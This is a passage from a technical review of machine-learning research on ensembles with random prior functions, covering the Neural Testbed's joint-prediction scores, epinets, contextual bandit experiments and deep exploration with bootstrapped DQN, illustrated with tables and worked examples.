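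*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) uses two coins to explain why joint predictions matter for decisions. One coin is fair, and the other always lands heads or always lands tails, with equal probability. A player who wants as many heads as possible should toss the unknown coin once, then keep it if it lands heads and switch to the fair coin otherwise. Over ten tosses, this strategy yields 7.25 heads on average, compared with 5 for the fair coin alone. A player who knows only that each coin has a 50% chance of heads on the next toss has no reason to try the unknown one.

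*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version by constructing a decision problem in which correct marginal predictions lead to choices no better than random guessing. In its smallest case, an agent guesses two labels and earns 1 if exactly one guess is right. If the two labels are always equal, guessing one of each always wins. An agent that treats the labels as independent coin tosses rates all four pairs of guesses equally, and wins half the time if it picks one at random. The paper also shows that accurate joint predictions guarantee good decisions. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected loss of reward is at most $\sqrt{2D}$, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the correct joint prediction to the agent's.

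### A benchmark made of random networks

The true label probabilities are unknown for ordinary data sets, so the Neural Testbed generates data for which they are known.

1. Draw a random ReLU network with two inputs, two hidden layers of 50 units and two outputs. This network is the truth.
2. Divide its outputs by a temperature of 0.01, 0.1 or 0.5 and convert them to probabilities for two classes. The labels are nearly deterministic at 0.01 and much noisier at 0.5.
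3. Draw between 1 and 1,000 training inputs from a standard normal distribution and sample a label for each.
4. Train the ensemble, draw new inputs from the same distribution, and sample their labels.
5. Average the logarithm of the true probability of these labels divided by the ensemble's probability.

The result is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which would be zero for an agent that knew the random network exactly. A few labels aren't enough to learn the network exactly, so even perfect Bayesian inference scores above zero. Osband and colleagues calculate the score for single labels and for ten labels together.

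They call the ensemble with additive priors *ensemble+*. They tuned it over ensemble sizes of 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100, five strengths of weight decay, and three bootstrapping options, including none. They tuned the seed ensemble over the same sizes. Larger seed ensembles scored better, but beyond ten members the gain was within the margin of error.

The table gives average scores, where lower is better for the two divergences.

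| Method | Accuracy | One label | Ten labels together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 79.3% | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Seed ensemble | 79.2% | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | 79.3% | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Variational inference | 79.2% | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Hypermodel | 79.3% | 0.130 | 1.107 |
| Ensemble+ | 79.0% | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo | 79.6% | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The seed ensemble's score on ten labels was almost the same as a single network's, which can't represent disagreement. Ensemble+ lowered the score by 25%. Markov chain Monte Carlo, a slow method that would reach the exact posterior with unlimited computation, had the best score. Ensemble+ closed 83% of the gap between the seed ensemble and Markov chain Monte Carlo. Like ensemble+, the hypermodel uses an additive prior and did well on joint predictions. It is a network that turns a random vector into the weights of another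 network.

If the Monte Carlo result were exact Bayesian inference, the divergence $D$ in the guarantee would be 0.41 for the seed ensemble and 0.07 for ensemble+. The guarantee would then limit lost reward to 0.90 and 0.37 respectively, out of a possible 1. That is almost uninformative for the seed ensemble and loose for ensemble+, so a direct test on decisions is better evidence. In such a test, the agents' regret in bandit problems correlated closely with their joint scores but not significantly with their marginal scores.

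At medium noise, the priors helped only when training data were scarce, and in two dimensions 100 points is already plenty. The average predictions of the two kinds of ensemble mostly agreed, but plots of individual members show why the priors helped. The members of ensemble+ had clearly different class boundaries, whereas those of the seed ensemble had collapsed to similar ones.

However, this comparison doesn't isolate the priors, because the tuning of ensemble+ could also turn on bootstrapping.

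### Why the test repeats pairs of inputs

Scoring joint predictions at ten random test inputs works well in two dimensions, where some of the inputs are likely to be close together. In 100 dimensions, two random inputs are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine typically about 0.1 in absolute value, so knowing the label at one barely helps predict the label at the other. The joint prediction is then close to the product of the ten marginal predictions, and the score can no longer be used to tell whether the ensemble members disagree.

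*Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2022) explains this with a bag of 1,000 coins, each with its own unknown bias. If a tester draws ten coins, putting each back before drawing the next, there is a 96% chance that all ten are different. In that case, the test can't distinguish an agent that learns from repeated tosses of a coin from one that doesn't. In logistic regression with five or more input dimensions, even with 10,000 test inputs, the best possible agent's loss was still more than half that of an agent that always predicts 50%.

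Repeating a single input ten times would fix this, but an agent could then get a perfect score in the coin problem by assuming that all the coins have the same bias. Osband and colleagues therefore use *dyadic sampling*, drawing two inputs at random and filling the batch of ten by choosing one of the two each time. The ensemble has to predict that labels at the same input are correlated without assuming that labels at different inputs are.

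In 100 dimensions, the methods did not differ significantly under ordinary sampling, but they differed clearly under dyadic sampling, ranking in the same order as in the original two-dimensional test. Ensemble+ again beat the seed ensemble when data were scarce, and the largest training set at which priors gave a clear advantage grew with the number of dimensions. Using two anchor inputs is a heuristic, and Osband and colleagues acknowledge that someone could design an agent that does well on pairs and badly on larger groups.

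They also tested the methods on ten real data sets, from measurements of iris flowers to CIFAR-10, with small fully connected networks. After tuning, the methods didn't differ significantly in their marginal scores but differed greatly in their joint scores. Across the seven methods, the joint scores on real data had a correlation of 0.94 with those on the Testbed.

### Priors and bootstrapping tested separately

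In 2022, Dwaracherla and colleagues isolated the effect of the prior by comparing three ensembles: one whose members differed only in their random seeds, one with additive priors, and one with both additive priors and bootstrapping. On the Testbed, each ensemble had 100 members with two hidden layers of 50 units. The prior functions were random networks with the same architecture as the network that generated the data. For bootstrapping, each member ignored each training example with probability one half.

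For problems with 100 input dimensions, none of the ensembles differed significantly from a single network on marginal predictions. On joint predictions, with settings tuned for each problem, the seed ensemble was somewhat better than a single network, and the ensemble with priors was much better than both. Adding bootstrapping to the priors gave almost no further improvement, although it helped when the same settings were used for every problem. With few training points and nearly noiseless labels, the seed ensemble did little better than an agent that always predicts 50%.

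So the priors account for most of the gain, whose source the earlier comparison left unclear. Bootstrapping mattered when labels were more reliable for some inputs than others. In this variant, Dwaracherla and colleagues changed 25% of the training labels from class 1 to class 0. Priors again improved the joint score over seeds alone, and bootstrapping improved it further, while the marginal scores stayed close together. In ten dimensions, most of the extra gain came at intermediate training sizes, because the prior dominates with very few examples and the posterior is too narrow to allow much improvement with very many.

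That fits the linear model, in which ensemble members disagree because of their prior draws where there are no data and because of label noise where there are.

### CIFAR-10 with 10 to 50,000 images

Dwaracherla and colleagues then repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 photographs. They trained eleven-layer convolutional networks on 10, 100, 1,000 or all 50,000 training images and tested them on the full test set. Each member's prior was a much smaller random convolutional network with three layers of 4, 8 and 4 channels. Its output was added to the member's output before conversion to probabilities. The weight decay was tuned for the seed ensemble, so this setting did not disadvantage it.

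Averaged over the four training sizes, the two kinds of 100-member ensemble had similar marginal log-loss, and both improved somewhat on a single network. The ensemble with priors had much lower joint log-loss than the seed ensemble, and this advantage was larger with fewer training images.

A second comparison used ensembles of ten members and chose the best of four prior scales for each training size. Priors again clearly improved joint predictions, and bootstrapping added nothing. Bootstrapping that dropped half the examples was worse on both scores. With ten training images, each member would train on only about five. Dwaracherla and colleagues suspect that bootstrapping did badly because the labels have little noise and the ensemble is small. In another test, with 1% of the labels randomised, bootstrapping hurt the marginal predictions of small ensembles but helped those of larger ones.

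The gap between plain deep ensembles and ensembles with random prior functions was wider with 100 members than with ten. The 100-member ensembles used a fixed prior scale of 30, while the ten-member ensembles had their scale tuned for each problem, so better tuning can't explain the wider gap.

A likely explanation is that joint predictions require a member that is right about both inputs in a pair. Suppose that the training data give no information about the labels of two photographs, and that each member picks one of ten classes at random for each photograph and is nearly certain of it. Each member then has a 1% chance of being right about both. With ten members, the chance that none is right about both is 90%, and in that case the ensemble's joint log-loss is very high. With 100 members, that chance falls to 37%. If exactly one of the 100 is right about both, the joint log-loss for the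 batch of ten labels is about $\ln 100\approx4.6$, compared with 23.0 for an ensemble whose members all give every class 10%.

Adding members to an ensemble helps little if they all make the same prediction, which is probably why the seed ensembles on the Testbed stopped improving measurably after ten members.

The way these experiments score real photographs may favour disagreement between ensemble members too much. CIFAR-10 has one label per image, so when a batch contains the same photograph five times, the test repeats the same label five times. If 60% of people would call a blurred picture a cat and 40% a dog, ten people would all agree only 0.6% of the time, but the repeated labels always agree. Two members that confidently predict different animals then score better than two that both correctly assign 60% to cat and 40% to dog. The human labels in CIFAR-10H would allow a fairer test,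 in which each repetition uses a different person's label.

### Corrupted labels

Priors didn't help in one of the CIFAR-10 experiments. Using the full training set, Dwaracherla and colleagues replaced the labels of 25% of the images in five of the ten classes with random labels from the other five, so only half the classes had reliable labels. All the ensembles had ten members, and the results are averages over five runs.

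The ensemble with priors scored about the same as the seed ensemble, but bootstrapping helped. Dropping 10% or 25% of the examples for each member clearly improved joint predictions, and dropping 10% also improved marginal predictions.

Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that priors made from random convolutional networks might be ineffective when labels are corrupted. Corruption alone is unlikely to be the reason, because priors still helped on the Testbed after 25% of the labels in one class had been flipped. The amount of data may also explain the result. The CIFAR-10 experiment used all 50,000 training images, and the benefit of priors had already been smallest with large training sets. With so many images, each member's trainable network can learn to cancel its own prior on almost any similar image, and what remains is too small to change the score. The Testbed averages, by contrast,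 include many problems with little data.

The prior scale was tuned over 0, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10, and an additive prior with scale 0 is just a seed ensemble. Tuning could therefore select the seed ensemble, so a tie is close to the worst result the ensemble with priors could get. The tie doesn't rule out that larger priors did harm.

An experiment with corrupted labels and only 100 or 1,000 images would separate the two explanations. If the priors regained their advantage, the amount of data would be the main reason they had lost it.

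### Epinets

An ensemble of 100 large networks costs 100 times as much to train as one. *Epistemic Neural Networks* proposes a cheaper method, the *epinet*, which also depends on an additive prior. An epinet is a small network attached to a large one. It takes the large network's internal features and a random vector $z$, and the combined prediction is

$$f(x,z)=\mu(x)+\sigma^{L}(x,z)+\sigma^{P}(x,z).$$

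Here $\mu$ is the large network, $\sigma^L$ is the part of the epinet that learns, and $\sigma^P$ is the additive prior. Each value of $z$ acts like one ensemble member, so drawing 1,000 values gives 1,000 members with one pass through the large network. On the Testbed, the prior consists of eight tiny random networks weighted by $z$.

On the Testbed, the epinet gave better joint predictions than a seed ensemble of 100 members, though it had less than twice the parameters of a single member. Osband and colleagues write that ensembles also need prior functions to perform well there when data are scarce.

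On ImageNet they attached epinets to pretrained residual networks and compared them with ensembles of up to 100 ResNet-50 networks. The epinets hardly changed the marginal predictions but gave far lower joint log-loss than the largest ensemble. The results were similar on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes. To check that the repeated photographs in dyadic sampling didn't distort the comparison, they also cropped and flipped each copy at random. All the losses rose, but those of the epinets were still much lower than those of the ensembles.

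These results don't show how much of the lead comes from the prior. The ImageNet ensembles had no priors, and the epinets also differ from them in architecture, training and number of members. Osband and colleagues call the design and size of the prior essential. On the Testbed, joint predictions got worse when they made the prior much smaller or much larger. A smaller prior improved the marginal score but hurt the joint score, which supports a role for the prior within an epinet.

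Sharpening all the probabilities after training also improved the ImageNet epinets, most of all on joint predictions. Part of the gap between methods on real images could therefore reflect how confident the individual members are, rather than how much they disagree.

### Familiar inputs and matching priors

All the comparisons of ensembles with and without priors in this series used test inputs from the same distribution as the training inputs, so they don't test how an ensemble trained on images of animals and vehicles behaves on images of house numbers.

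The experiments with little data are still relevant to out-of-distribution uncertainty. After ten training images, a new photograph of a dog comes from the same source as the training data, but those images provide little information about its label. The ensemble members should therefore disagree about the label, but seed ensembles disagreed too little, which is the same failure as collapse in a gap between training points. The result for the full CIFAR-10 training set is less informative about unfamiliar images, because the data already determine most of the labels.

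The Testbed could test predictions on unfamiliar inputs, since the random network that generates the data gives a correct probability for every possible input. An experimenter could train on standard normal inputs and test on inputs from a distribution three times as wide. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) studies shifted data with epinets and ensembles of 1 to 30 ResNet-50 networks. Its ensembles consist of independently trained networks without priors, so the design can't isolate the effect of a prior.

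The Testbed is also unusually favourable to priors. In *The Neural Testbed*, Osband and colleagues drew the prior functions of ensemble+ from the same process that generated the data, and set their scale with a formula that includes the temperature. In a real problem the experimenter knows neither the process nor the temperature. A well-matched prior makes the ensemble members disagree in the ways the true function could vary, so the gain on the Testbed is probably larger than a mismatched prior would give.

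Tests with other generating networks reduce this worry somewhat. Osband and colleagues kept the tuned agents but replaced the generating network's ReLU units with six other kinds, then varied its width from 5 to 100 units. The ranking of methods by joint score stayed nearly the same, whereas the marginal rankings could reverse. But each new generating network was still a similar random network with the same normally distributed inputs, and none created a mismatch as severe as that between a nearly straight prior and a function that varies quickly between clusters of data.

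CIFAR-10 is a harder test of the same point because the process that assigns labels to photographs is unknown, and a tiny random convolutional network is unlikely to resemble it. The priors improved joint predictions there too, as long as the labels were clean and the prior scale was reasonable.

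## Bandit experiments

Random priors improved joint predictions on the Neural Testbed, and in theory better joint predictions lead to better decisions. Bandit problems test those decisions directly. In a *contextual bandit*, an agent repeatedly sees a description of the current situation, called the context, and picks one of several actions. It sees the reward only for the action it picked. For example, a website might choose which article to show each visitor. Each choice affects only the immediate reward, so bandits are simpler than tasks that require exploration over many steps.

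Random prior functions did much better than random seeds alone in the one bandit experiment that isolated their effect, but that experiment used a linear model. The best-known comparison of neural networks on bandits tested ensembles, but none with priors.

### Why agreement costs reward

Suppose an agent uses Thompson sampling, following one randomly drawn ensemble member at each step. Action A has an average reward of 0.5 and action B 0.8, but B's first few rewards were low, and all ten members now predict 0.3 for it. The agent therefore never chooses B, gets no new data about it, and repeats the mistake after retraining. After 10,000 steps, its expected total reward is 3,000 lower than if it had always chosen B. If a single member predicted a higher reward for B than for A, the agent would try B about once in ten steps and soon learn its value. The opposite mistake corrects itself, because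 an agent that overestimates an action takes it and observes the lower rewards.

Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek (2018), in *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown*, point out that comparing an agent's approximate posterior with the exact posterior can make a bad approximation look good. An agent stuck on a poor action collects plenty of data about it, so its beliefs about that action may closely match the exact posterior. For the actions it neglects, both posteriors may still be close to the prior. The two posteriors then differ little, although the agent has lost a great deal of reward.

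Too much disagreement also hurts performance. Riquelme and colleagues tested two simplified posteriors for linear models, both of which ignore correlations between the weights. The wide version keeps each weight's variance, and the narrow version shrinks it when weights are correlated, to 19% for two weights with a correlation of 0.9. In a synthetic problem with 20 actions, the narrow version beat the exact posterior, while the wide version did badly in 30 dimensions because it explored too much in many of them at once. On a real data set, Covertype, the wide version had 95% of the regret of choosing at random, compared with 34% for both the exact posterior and the narrow version. An additive prior with too large a scale could fail in the same way.

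### Ensembles without priors in the 2018 Showdown

Riquelme and colleagues built eight bandit problems from real data. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits* (2025), which reuses these data sets and adds others, describes several of them. In Covertype, the context is 54 features of a patch of Colorado forest, and the seven actions are guesses at the type of tree cover there. In Statlog, the context is nine readings from a space shuttle, and the actions are guesses at the state of its radiator system.

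In the Mushroom problem, an agent can get stuck refusing every mushroom. Eating a safe mushroom gives a reward of 5, eating a poisonous one gives 5 or −35 with equal chance, and leaving a mushroom alone gives 0. If half the mushrooms are safe, eating blindly gives an average reward of −5, so an agent that can't yet tell them apart will stop eating and learn nothing more. Refusing every mushroom gives half the regret of choosing at random. The worst neural-network method in the Showdown, an approximation based on alpha-divergences, had 54% of the regret of random choice in all three of its versions, close to the result of refusing every mushroom. Riquelme and colleagues suspect that its uncertainty estimates hadn't finished training when the agent acted on them.

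All the networks had two hidden layers of 100 units and one output per action. By default they trained briefly after every 20 steps. The agent tried each action three times at the start. Each result is an average over 50 runs, each with the contexts in a different order. Most methods came in three versions, one with settings guessed in advance, one tuned on Mushroom and one tuned on Statlog.

The bootstrapped ensemble adds each new observation to each network's data with probability $p$. The default version has ten networks and $p=1$, so every network sees all the data, which makes this version a seed ensemble despite its name.

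The main alternative puts a *Bayesian linear layer* on top of a single network. The network learns as usual, and for each action an exact Bayesian linear regression predicts rewards from the network's last hidden layer. The agent samples the regression weights from their posterior. This posterior has a closed form, so it can't be undertrained, and each action has its own explicit prior.

The table gives regret as a percentage of the regret from random choices. The mean rank covers all the problems and 53 variants of the methods, and lower is better throughout.

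| Method | Mean rank | Mushroom | Statlog | Covertype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, always takes the best-looking action | 28.7 | 6.7 | 2.9 | 27.7 |
| Ten networks, $p=1$ | 22.4 | 5.6 | 0.7 | 26.2 |
| Two networks, $p=0.95$ (tuned on Mushroom) | 22.6 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 31.3 |
| Three networks, $p=0.92$ (tuned on Statlog) | 22.9 | 3.9 | 0.5 | 25.5 |
| Bayesian linear layer | 22.0 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 29.9 |
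| Bayesian linear layer (tuned on Statlog) | 17.4 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 27.6 |
| Bayesian linear regression on the raw context | 13.9 | 2.4 | 7.3 | 34.0 |

The ensembles ranked in the upper half. Ten networks clearly beat one on Statlog and Covertype, but the difference on Mushroom was within the error. Riquelme and colleagues note that one action is best about 80% of the time on Statlog, so a single network can settle on it too early. They were surprised that tuning chose only two or three networks and that using ten did not significantly improve the results. This would be expected if the extra networks mostly repeated the predictions of the first few.

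The tuned Bayesian linear layer had the best average rank among network-based methods. Linear regression on the raw context ranked even better, but did much worse on Statlog and Covertype, which need a nonlinear model. On most of these problems, fast, stable fitting apparently matters more than exploration. Riquelme and colleagues found that the randomness of ordinary training often provided enough exploration by itself.

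The experiments also included ensembles with a single linear layer in place of each network. On Mushroom, ten linear members that saw all the data had a regret of 22,682, about the same as the 24,409 of one linear member, given standard errors above 2,400. The exact posterior had a regret of 5,300. With five members, adding each observation with probability 0.85 gave half the regret of adding every one, 15,208 against 30,389. Some of the regret clearly came from getting stuck. A linear agent that always took the best-looking action had a regret of 26,835, and taking a random action on 1% of steps reduced this to 8,523. The differences were much smaller on the other data sets, and on Statlog the ten-member seed ensemble had slightly less regret than the exact posterior.

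### A bandit that requires exploration

Riquelme and colleagues designed the *wheel bandit* because some of their real-data problems needed little exploration. The context is a random point in a disc of radius 1, and there are five actions. The first always gives a reward of about 1.2. The other four give about 1.0 almost everywhere, but beyond a distance $\delta$ from the centre, one of them gives about 50. The quadrant determines which one.

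With $\delta=0.95$, only 9.75% of contexts lie in the outer ring, where a random choice among the four actions finds the large reward one time in four. The three initial tries of each action therefore miss that reward in about 74% of runs. In those runs, every reward so far is close to 1, so every ensemble member can fit the data by rating the first action highest everywhere. An agent that follows these ratings loses about 4.8 in reward per step on average, although trying another action near the centre lowers the expected reward by only 0.2.

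The bootstrapped networks did not solve the wheel bandit and performed about as well as a single network. Riquelme and colleagues suggest that the networks mostly agreed and that the agent got stuck on the first action. The Bayesian linear layer was probably the best method, with little more than a tenth of the regret of the single networks and the methods built on them. Its explicit prior is a plausible reason, since the prior keeps some uncertainty about actions the agent has rarely tried. However, the layer also differs from the ensembles in its exact updates and learned noise level.

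The Showdown appeared in February 2018, before Osband and colleagues proposed additive priors later that year, so it tests only ensembles without them. It is unclear whether an additive prior would solve the wheel bandit. At $\delta=0.95$ the rewarding ring is only 0.05 wide, so once a member has cancelled a smooth prior on points just inside the ring, it will have nearly cancelled it in the ring as well. For a Fourier prior with a length scale of 0.5, cancelling it at a single point leaves about 10% of its standard deviation at a distance of 0.05. To leave more uncertainty in the ring, the prior would need to vary faster or have a large scale.

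Brief training can also make the agent explore too much. If the agent acts before the ensemble members have fully learned to cancel their additive priors, they will disagree even about actions they have seen many times. Riquelme and colleagues found that methods whose uncertainty estimates converged slowly did badly for a similar reason. When they trained one of these methods longer between decisions, its regret fell.

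Later work on the same problems doesn't settle how random prior functions compare with plain ensembles. *Deep Ensemble as a Gaussian Process Approximate Posterior* (2022) tested an ensemble that beat the baselines by clear margins on Covertype and Mushroom. Its members train together so that their predictions match a Gaussian process posterior, which brings in a prior over functions, but they lack the frozen random networks that random prior functions use. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits* focuses on Markov chain Monte Carlo methods. The missing experiment is a wheel bandit with two ensembles that differ only in whether their members have additive priors.

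### Ensemble sampling already had random priors

A year before the Showdown, *Ensemble Sampling* (Lu and Van Roy, 2017) proposed an ensemble for bandits that does randomise the prior.

1. Draw $M$ models from the prior.
2. At each step, pick one of them at random and take the action it rates highest.
3. Update all $M$ models with the observed reward, adding separate random noise to the reward for each model.

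For neural networks, member $k$ takes gradient steps to reduce

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_w^2}\sum_{t}\big(y_t+z_{t,k}-f_{\theta_k}(a_t)\big)^2+\frac{1}{\sigma_0^2}\,\lVert\theta_k-\theta_k^{0}\rVert^2,$$

where $a_t$ is the chosen action, $y_t$ the outcome, $z_{t,k}$ the added noise with variance $\sigma_w^2$, and $\theta_k^0$ the member's starting weights. This is an anchored ensemble with noisy labels, in which the starting weights also serve as the anchors. Lu and Van Roy suggest choosing $\sigma_0$ so that the models' predictions cover the plausible outcomes, which amounts to setting the prior scale by hand.

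In a linear model, this procedure draws exact samples from the posterior if the sequence of actions is fixed in advance. In a bandit, the members influence which actions the agent takes and so which data they all receive. Lu and Van Roy published a bound on the extra regret this can cause, but *An Analysis of Ensemble Sampling* (Qin, Wen and colleagues, 2022) reports that a flaw in the analysis has put that bound in doubt, and proves a new one for linear bandits. The original bound also called for impractically large ensembles. With four actions and 10,000 steps, it would take about 30,000 members to guarantee that the extra regret per step stays below 10% of the gap between the best and worst actions.

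A modest number of ensemble members seems to be enough in practice. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) tested ensemble sampling on a bandit whose rewards came from a random two-layer network. Ensemble sampling beat agents that usually take the best-looking action but sometimes choose at random, even when those agents used the best-tuned schedule for random choices. An ensemble of 30 members did very well. Smaller ensembles behaved more greedily, which can help over short horizons but makes the agent prone to settling on a worse action.

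A small ensemble can fail to explore an action because it keeps the same few members, whereas exact Thompson sampling draws a new model at every step. Suppose an untried action has a 5% chance of being the best under the posterior. Exact Thompson sampling tries it after about 20 steps on average. With ten independent members, there is a 60% chance that none predicts the highest reward for it, and then the agent won't try it until new data change a member's predictions. With 30 members the chance is 21%, and with 100 it is 0.6%. Random priors make it possible for a member to predict the highest reward for the untried action, but a small ensemble may still have no such member.

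The tutorial compares ensemble sampling with agents that explore by choosing actions at random, so it doesn't measure how much of ensemble sampling's advantage comes from the prior.

### Seeds, priors and bootstrapping in a linear bandit

In 2022, Dwaracherla and colleagues used a small bandit to compare three kinds of ensemble: one whose members differed only in their random seeds, one with random priors, and one with both random priors and bootstrapping. They tuned each to minimise its final regret. The bandit had four actions, each described by two random numbers. A hidden pair of randomly drawn weights determined each action's average reward, and the noise in the rewards varied between actions.

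The ensembles were infinitely large, which an agent can achieve in a linear model by drawing new random terms and fitting a new member at every step. A shortage of members therefore can't affect the results. The seeds-only ensemble had by far the highest regret. The ensemble with priors did much better, and the one with priors and bootstrapping did best.

The seed ensemble does poorly because its linear models share a penalty and therefore all reach the same estimate, so the agent never explores on purpose. For example, suppose the actions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with true weights 0.5 and 1. If the agent starts with the first action, its estimate of $\theta_1$ becomes positive while its estimate of $\theta_2$ stays at zero, so it keeps taking the first action and incurs a regret of 0.5 at every step. With prior draws of standard deviation 1, about 31% of members estimate the second action's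 reward at above 0.5, and the agent soon tries it.

The experiment shows that an agent does badly when its ensemble members don't disagree. It doesn't show how badly an ensemble of neural networks with different random seeds would do, because the seeds can act as an implicit prior.

The gain from bootstrapping probably carries over better, because it concerns actions the agent has already tried. Suppose that (1, 0) has a mean reward of 1.0, a second action is known to have a mean reward of 0.9, and the first reward from (1, 0) is 0.6. With a noise variance of 0.1, a reward this low or lower occurs about one time in ten. It brings the estimate of $\theta_1$ to 0.55. With priors and label noise, the members' standard deviation is 0.30, so 12% of them still rate (1, 0) above 0.9 and the agent returns to it within about eight steps. With priors alone, the standard deviation is only 0.09, and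 the agent would return on about one draw in 20,000. A larger prior scale would widen that spread, but it would also make the agent overrate some actions it has never tried.

### A neural bandit with 1,000 actions

*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) moves the test to neural networks and examines whether agents with better joint predictions also have less regret. It begins with a larger version of the Testbed's two-coin problem, with $A$ actions. The agent knows that all but one of these actions give a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. The remaining action either always gives 1 or always gives 0, and both cases are equally likely.

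An agent that uses only marginal predictions can't tell the unknown action from the others. With 1,000 actions, it takes about 1,000 steps to find the unknown one, and its expected regret is about 250. Exact Thompson sampling tries the unknown action almost at once, because half the time it samples the hypothesis that this action always gives a reward of 1. Its expected regret is 0.5 regardless of the number of actions.

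The main experiment has 1,000 actions, each a random vector with 100 dimensions. The reward for an action is 1 or 0, and a random network from the Neural Testbed determines the probability of a 1. Each agent takes 50,000 steps, with one training update after each. Results are averaged over 30 random seeds. The six agents are a single network, a seed ensemble, dropout, an ensemble with additive priors, a hypermodel and an epinet. The last three contain a random prior.

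The epinet had the lowest regret at every stage of learning and needed far less computation than the large ensembles. Across all agents and seeds, the quality of joint predictions on the Testbed correlated with bandit performance at 0.73 (interval 0.65 to 0.81), so joint scores account for roughly half of the variation in performance (0.73² ≈ 0.53). For marginal predictions, the correlation was −0.01 (−0.23 to 0.21).

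The correlation is good evidence that joint predictions matter more than marginal ones, but weaker evidence about priors. It covers only six kinds of agent, and many of its points are the same agent with a different seed. In the original Testbed results, the single network, the seed ensemble and dropout had nearly equal joint scores, and the methods with priors scored better. The correlation may therefore largely reflect the difference between agents with and without priors. It also doesn't show how much adding a prior to an otherwise identical ensemble reduces regret.

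Like the Testbed, the bandit is favourable to priors, because the epinet's frozen part is a mixture of networks drawn from the same distribution as the network that generates the rewards. The experimenters retuned only the weight decay and kept the other Testbed settings.

### Choosing which inputs to label

*A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling* (Mittal, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses ensembles to decide which data to collect. In one example, a hospital wants to measure how accurate a diagnostic system is for all patients, but has labels only for those whom doctors chose to screen. Labelling more patients is expensive, so the method picks the batches of patients whose labels should most reduce uncertainty about the system's accuracy. The problem resembles a bandit in which only the information gained matters, not the reward collected along the way.

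The planner simulates the labels that a batch might produce, updates the posterior on them, and calculates how much uncertainty would remain. This works with any model that gives a posterior. Mittal and colleagues demonstrate it with Gaussian processes and deep ensembles, and they list ensembles with additive priors among the suitable methods. Disagreement between ensemble members matters here for the same reason as in a bandit. If all the members agree about the unscreened patients, labelling those patients appears to offer nothing, and the plan will leave them out.

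The main findings of Mittal and colleagues are about planning and don't measure what the priors contribute compared with a plain ensemble. Looking one step ahead beat the usual rules for choosing what to label on both real and simulated data, and their method for optimising the plan needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples than a standard method for the same accuracy. They also observed that it is often hard to keep a model's beliefs accurate as more labels arrive.

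## Exploration in reinforcement learning

In full reinforcement learning, unlike in a bandit, each action also changes the situation, or *state*, that the agent faces next. A valuable discovery may take dozens of steps to reach, and the agent has to keep heading towards it before it earns any reward.

Additive priors had their clearest success in exploration. In 2018, Osband and colleagues found that agents with priors solved tasks with rare rewards on which the same agents without priors failed. Later results are more mixed. Anchored ensembles did worse than seed ensembles at several control tasks, and a 2026 study found that an additive prior can disrupt the learning it is meant to guide.

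### Bootstrapped DQN with priors

A value function $Q(s,a)$ gives the expected total future reward after an agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1. A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network trained to estimate this function, partly from its own earlier estimates. After a step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, the training target for $Q(s,a)$ is $r$ plus $\gamma$ times the highest value that an older copy of the network gives to any action in $s'$.

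Bootstrapped DQN trains an ensemble of $K$ such networks. The version with priors works as follows.

1. Give each member $k$ a trainable network $f_{\theta_k}$ and a frozen random network $p_k$. Its value estimate is $f_{\theta_k}+\beta p_k$.
2. At the start of an episode, draw one member at random and take the actions it rates highest until the episode ends.
3. Add each observed step to each member's data with probability one half.
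4. Train each member to reduce the squared difference between its estimate and its own target,

$$\Big(r+\gamma\max_{a'}\big(f_{\bar\theta_k}+\beta p_k\big)(s',a')-\big(f_{\theta_k}+\beta p_k\big)(s,a)\Big)^2,$$

where $\bar\theta_k$ are the weights of the older copy.

Step 2 keeps the agent's behavior consistent throughout an episode. Suppose an unexplored place lies ten steps to the left, and half the members rate left higher and half rate right higher. An agent that drew a new member at every step would reach it by going straight left in one of every 1,024 attempts on average. An agent that follows one member for the whole episode gets there about half the time. Osband and colleagues call this consistent exploration over many steps *deep exploration*.

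Step 4 passes the members' disagreement about a state back to earlier states. Suppose state A always leads to state B without a reward, and three members value B at 0.6, 0.1 and −0.4. If each member trains on its own target, they value A at nearly the same numbers, and the first member will go through A to reach B. If all three trained on their average of 0.1, they would agree at A, and their values there would not reflect the uncertainty about B. Osband and colleagues prove a related result for methods that learn a distribution of values by squared error. If the learned value and the target are independent, the best fit has zero variance however uncertain the target is.

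### Why an ensemble without rewards stops exploring

An ensemble trained only on zero rewards can fit them by predicting zero everywhere, and learning from its own value estimates doesn't help, because $0+\gamma\cdot0=0$. If the members converge to predicting zero and moving carries a small penalty, each soon assigns the highest value to standing still.

A prior that survives at unvisited states prevents this. The agent takes the action with the highest estimated value, so overestimating one action at such a state is enough to draw it there. Suppose there are two actions, and an ensemble member's values for them at an unvisited state are independent normal draws with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2. The larger value is positive 75% of the time and averages 0.11. Training targets carry this optimism back to the states that lead there. Once the agent visits the state and finds no reward,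 training removes the optimism there, and the agent next heads further out.

### A chain with one rewarding path

Osband and colleagues tested this on a family of tasks in which the agent starts in the top-left cell of an $N\times N$ grid and moves down one row per step, going left or right. Each move right gives a reward of $-0.01/N$, except at the right-hand edge, where the reward is 1. Moves left give no reward. Going right at every step earns a total of 0.99, and every other path earns zero or less. The action that moves the agent right is chosen at random for each cell and then stays fixed.

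An agent that acts at random finds the path on average once in $2^N$ episodes, which is about a million for $N=20$ and about $10^{18}$ for $N=60$. The experiment covered sizes $N$ from 5 to 60, with five random seeds and up to 500,000 episodes per run. It compared three bootstrapped ensembles of 20 members each, one with no prior, one anchored at its starting weights, and one with an additive prior.

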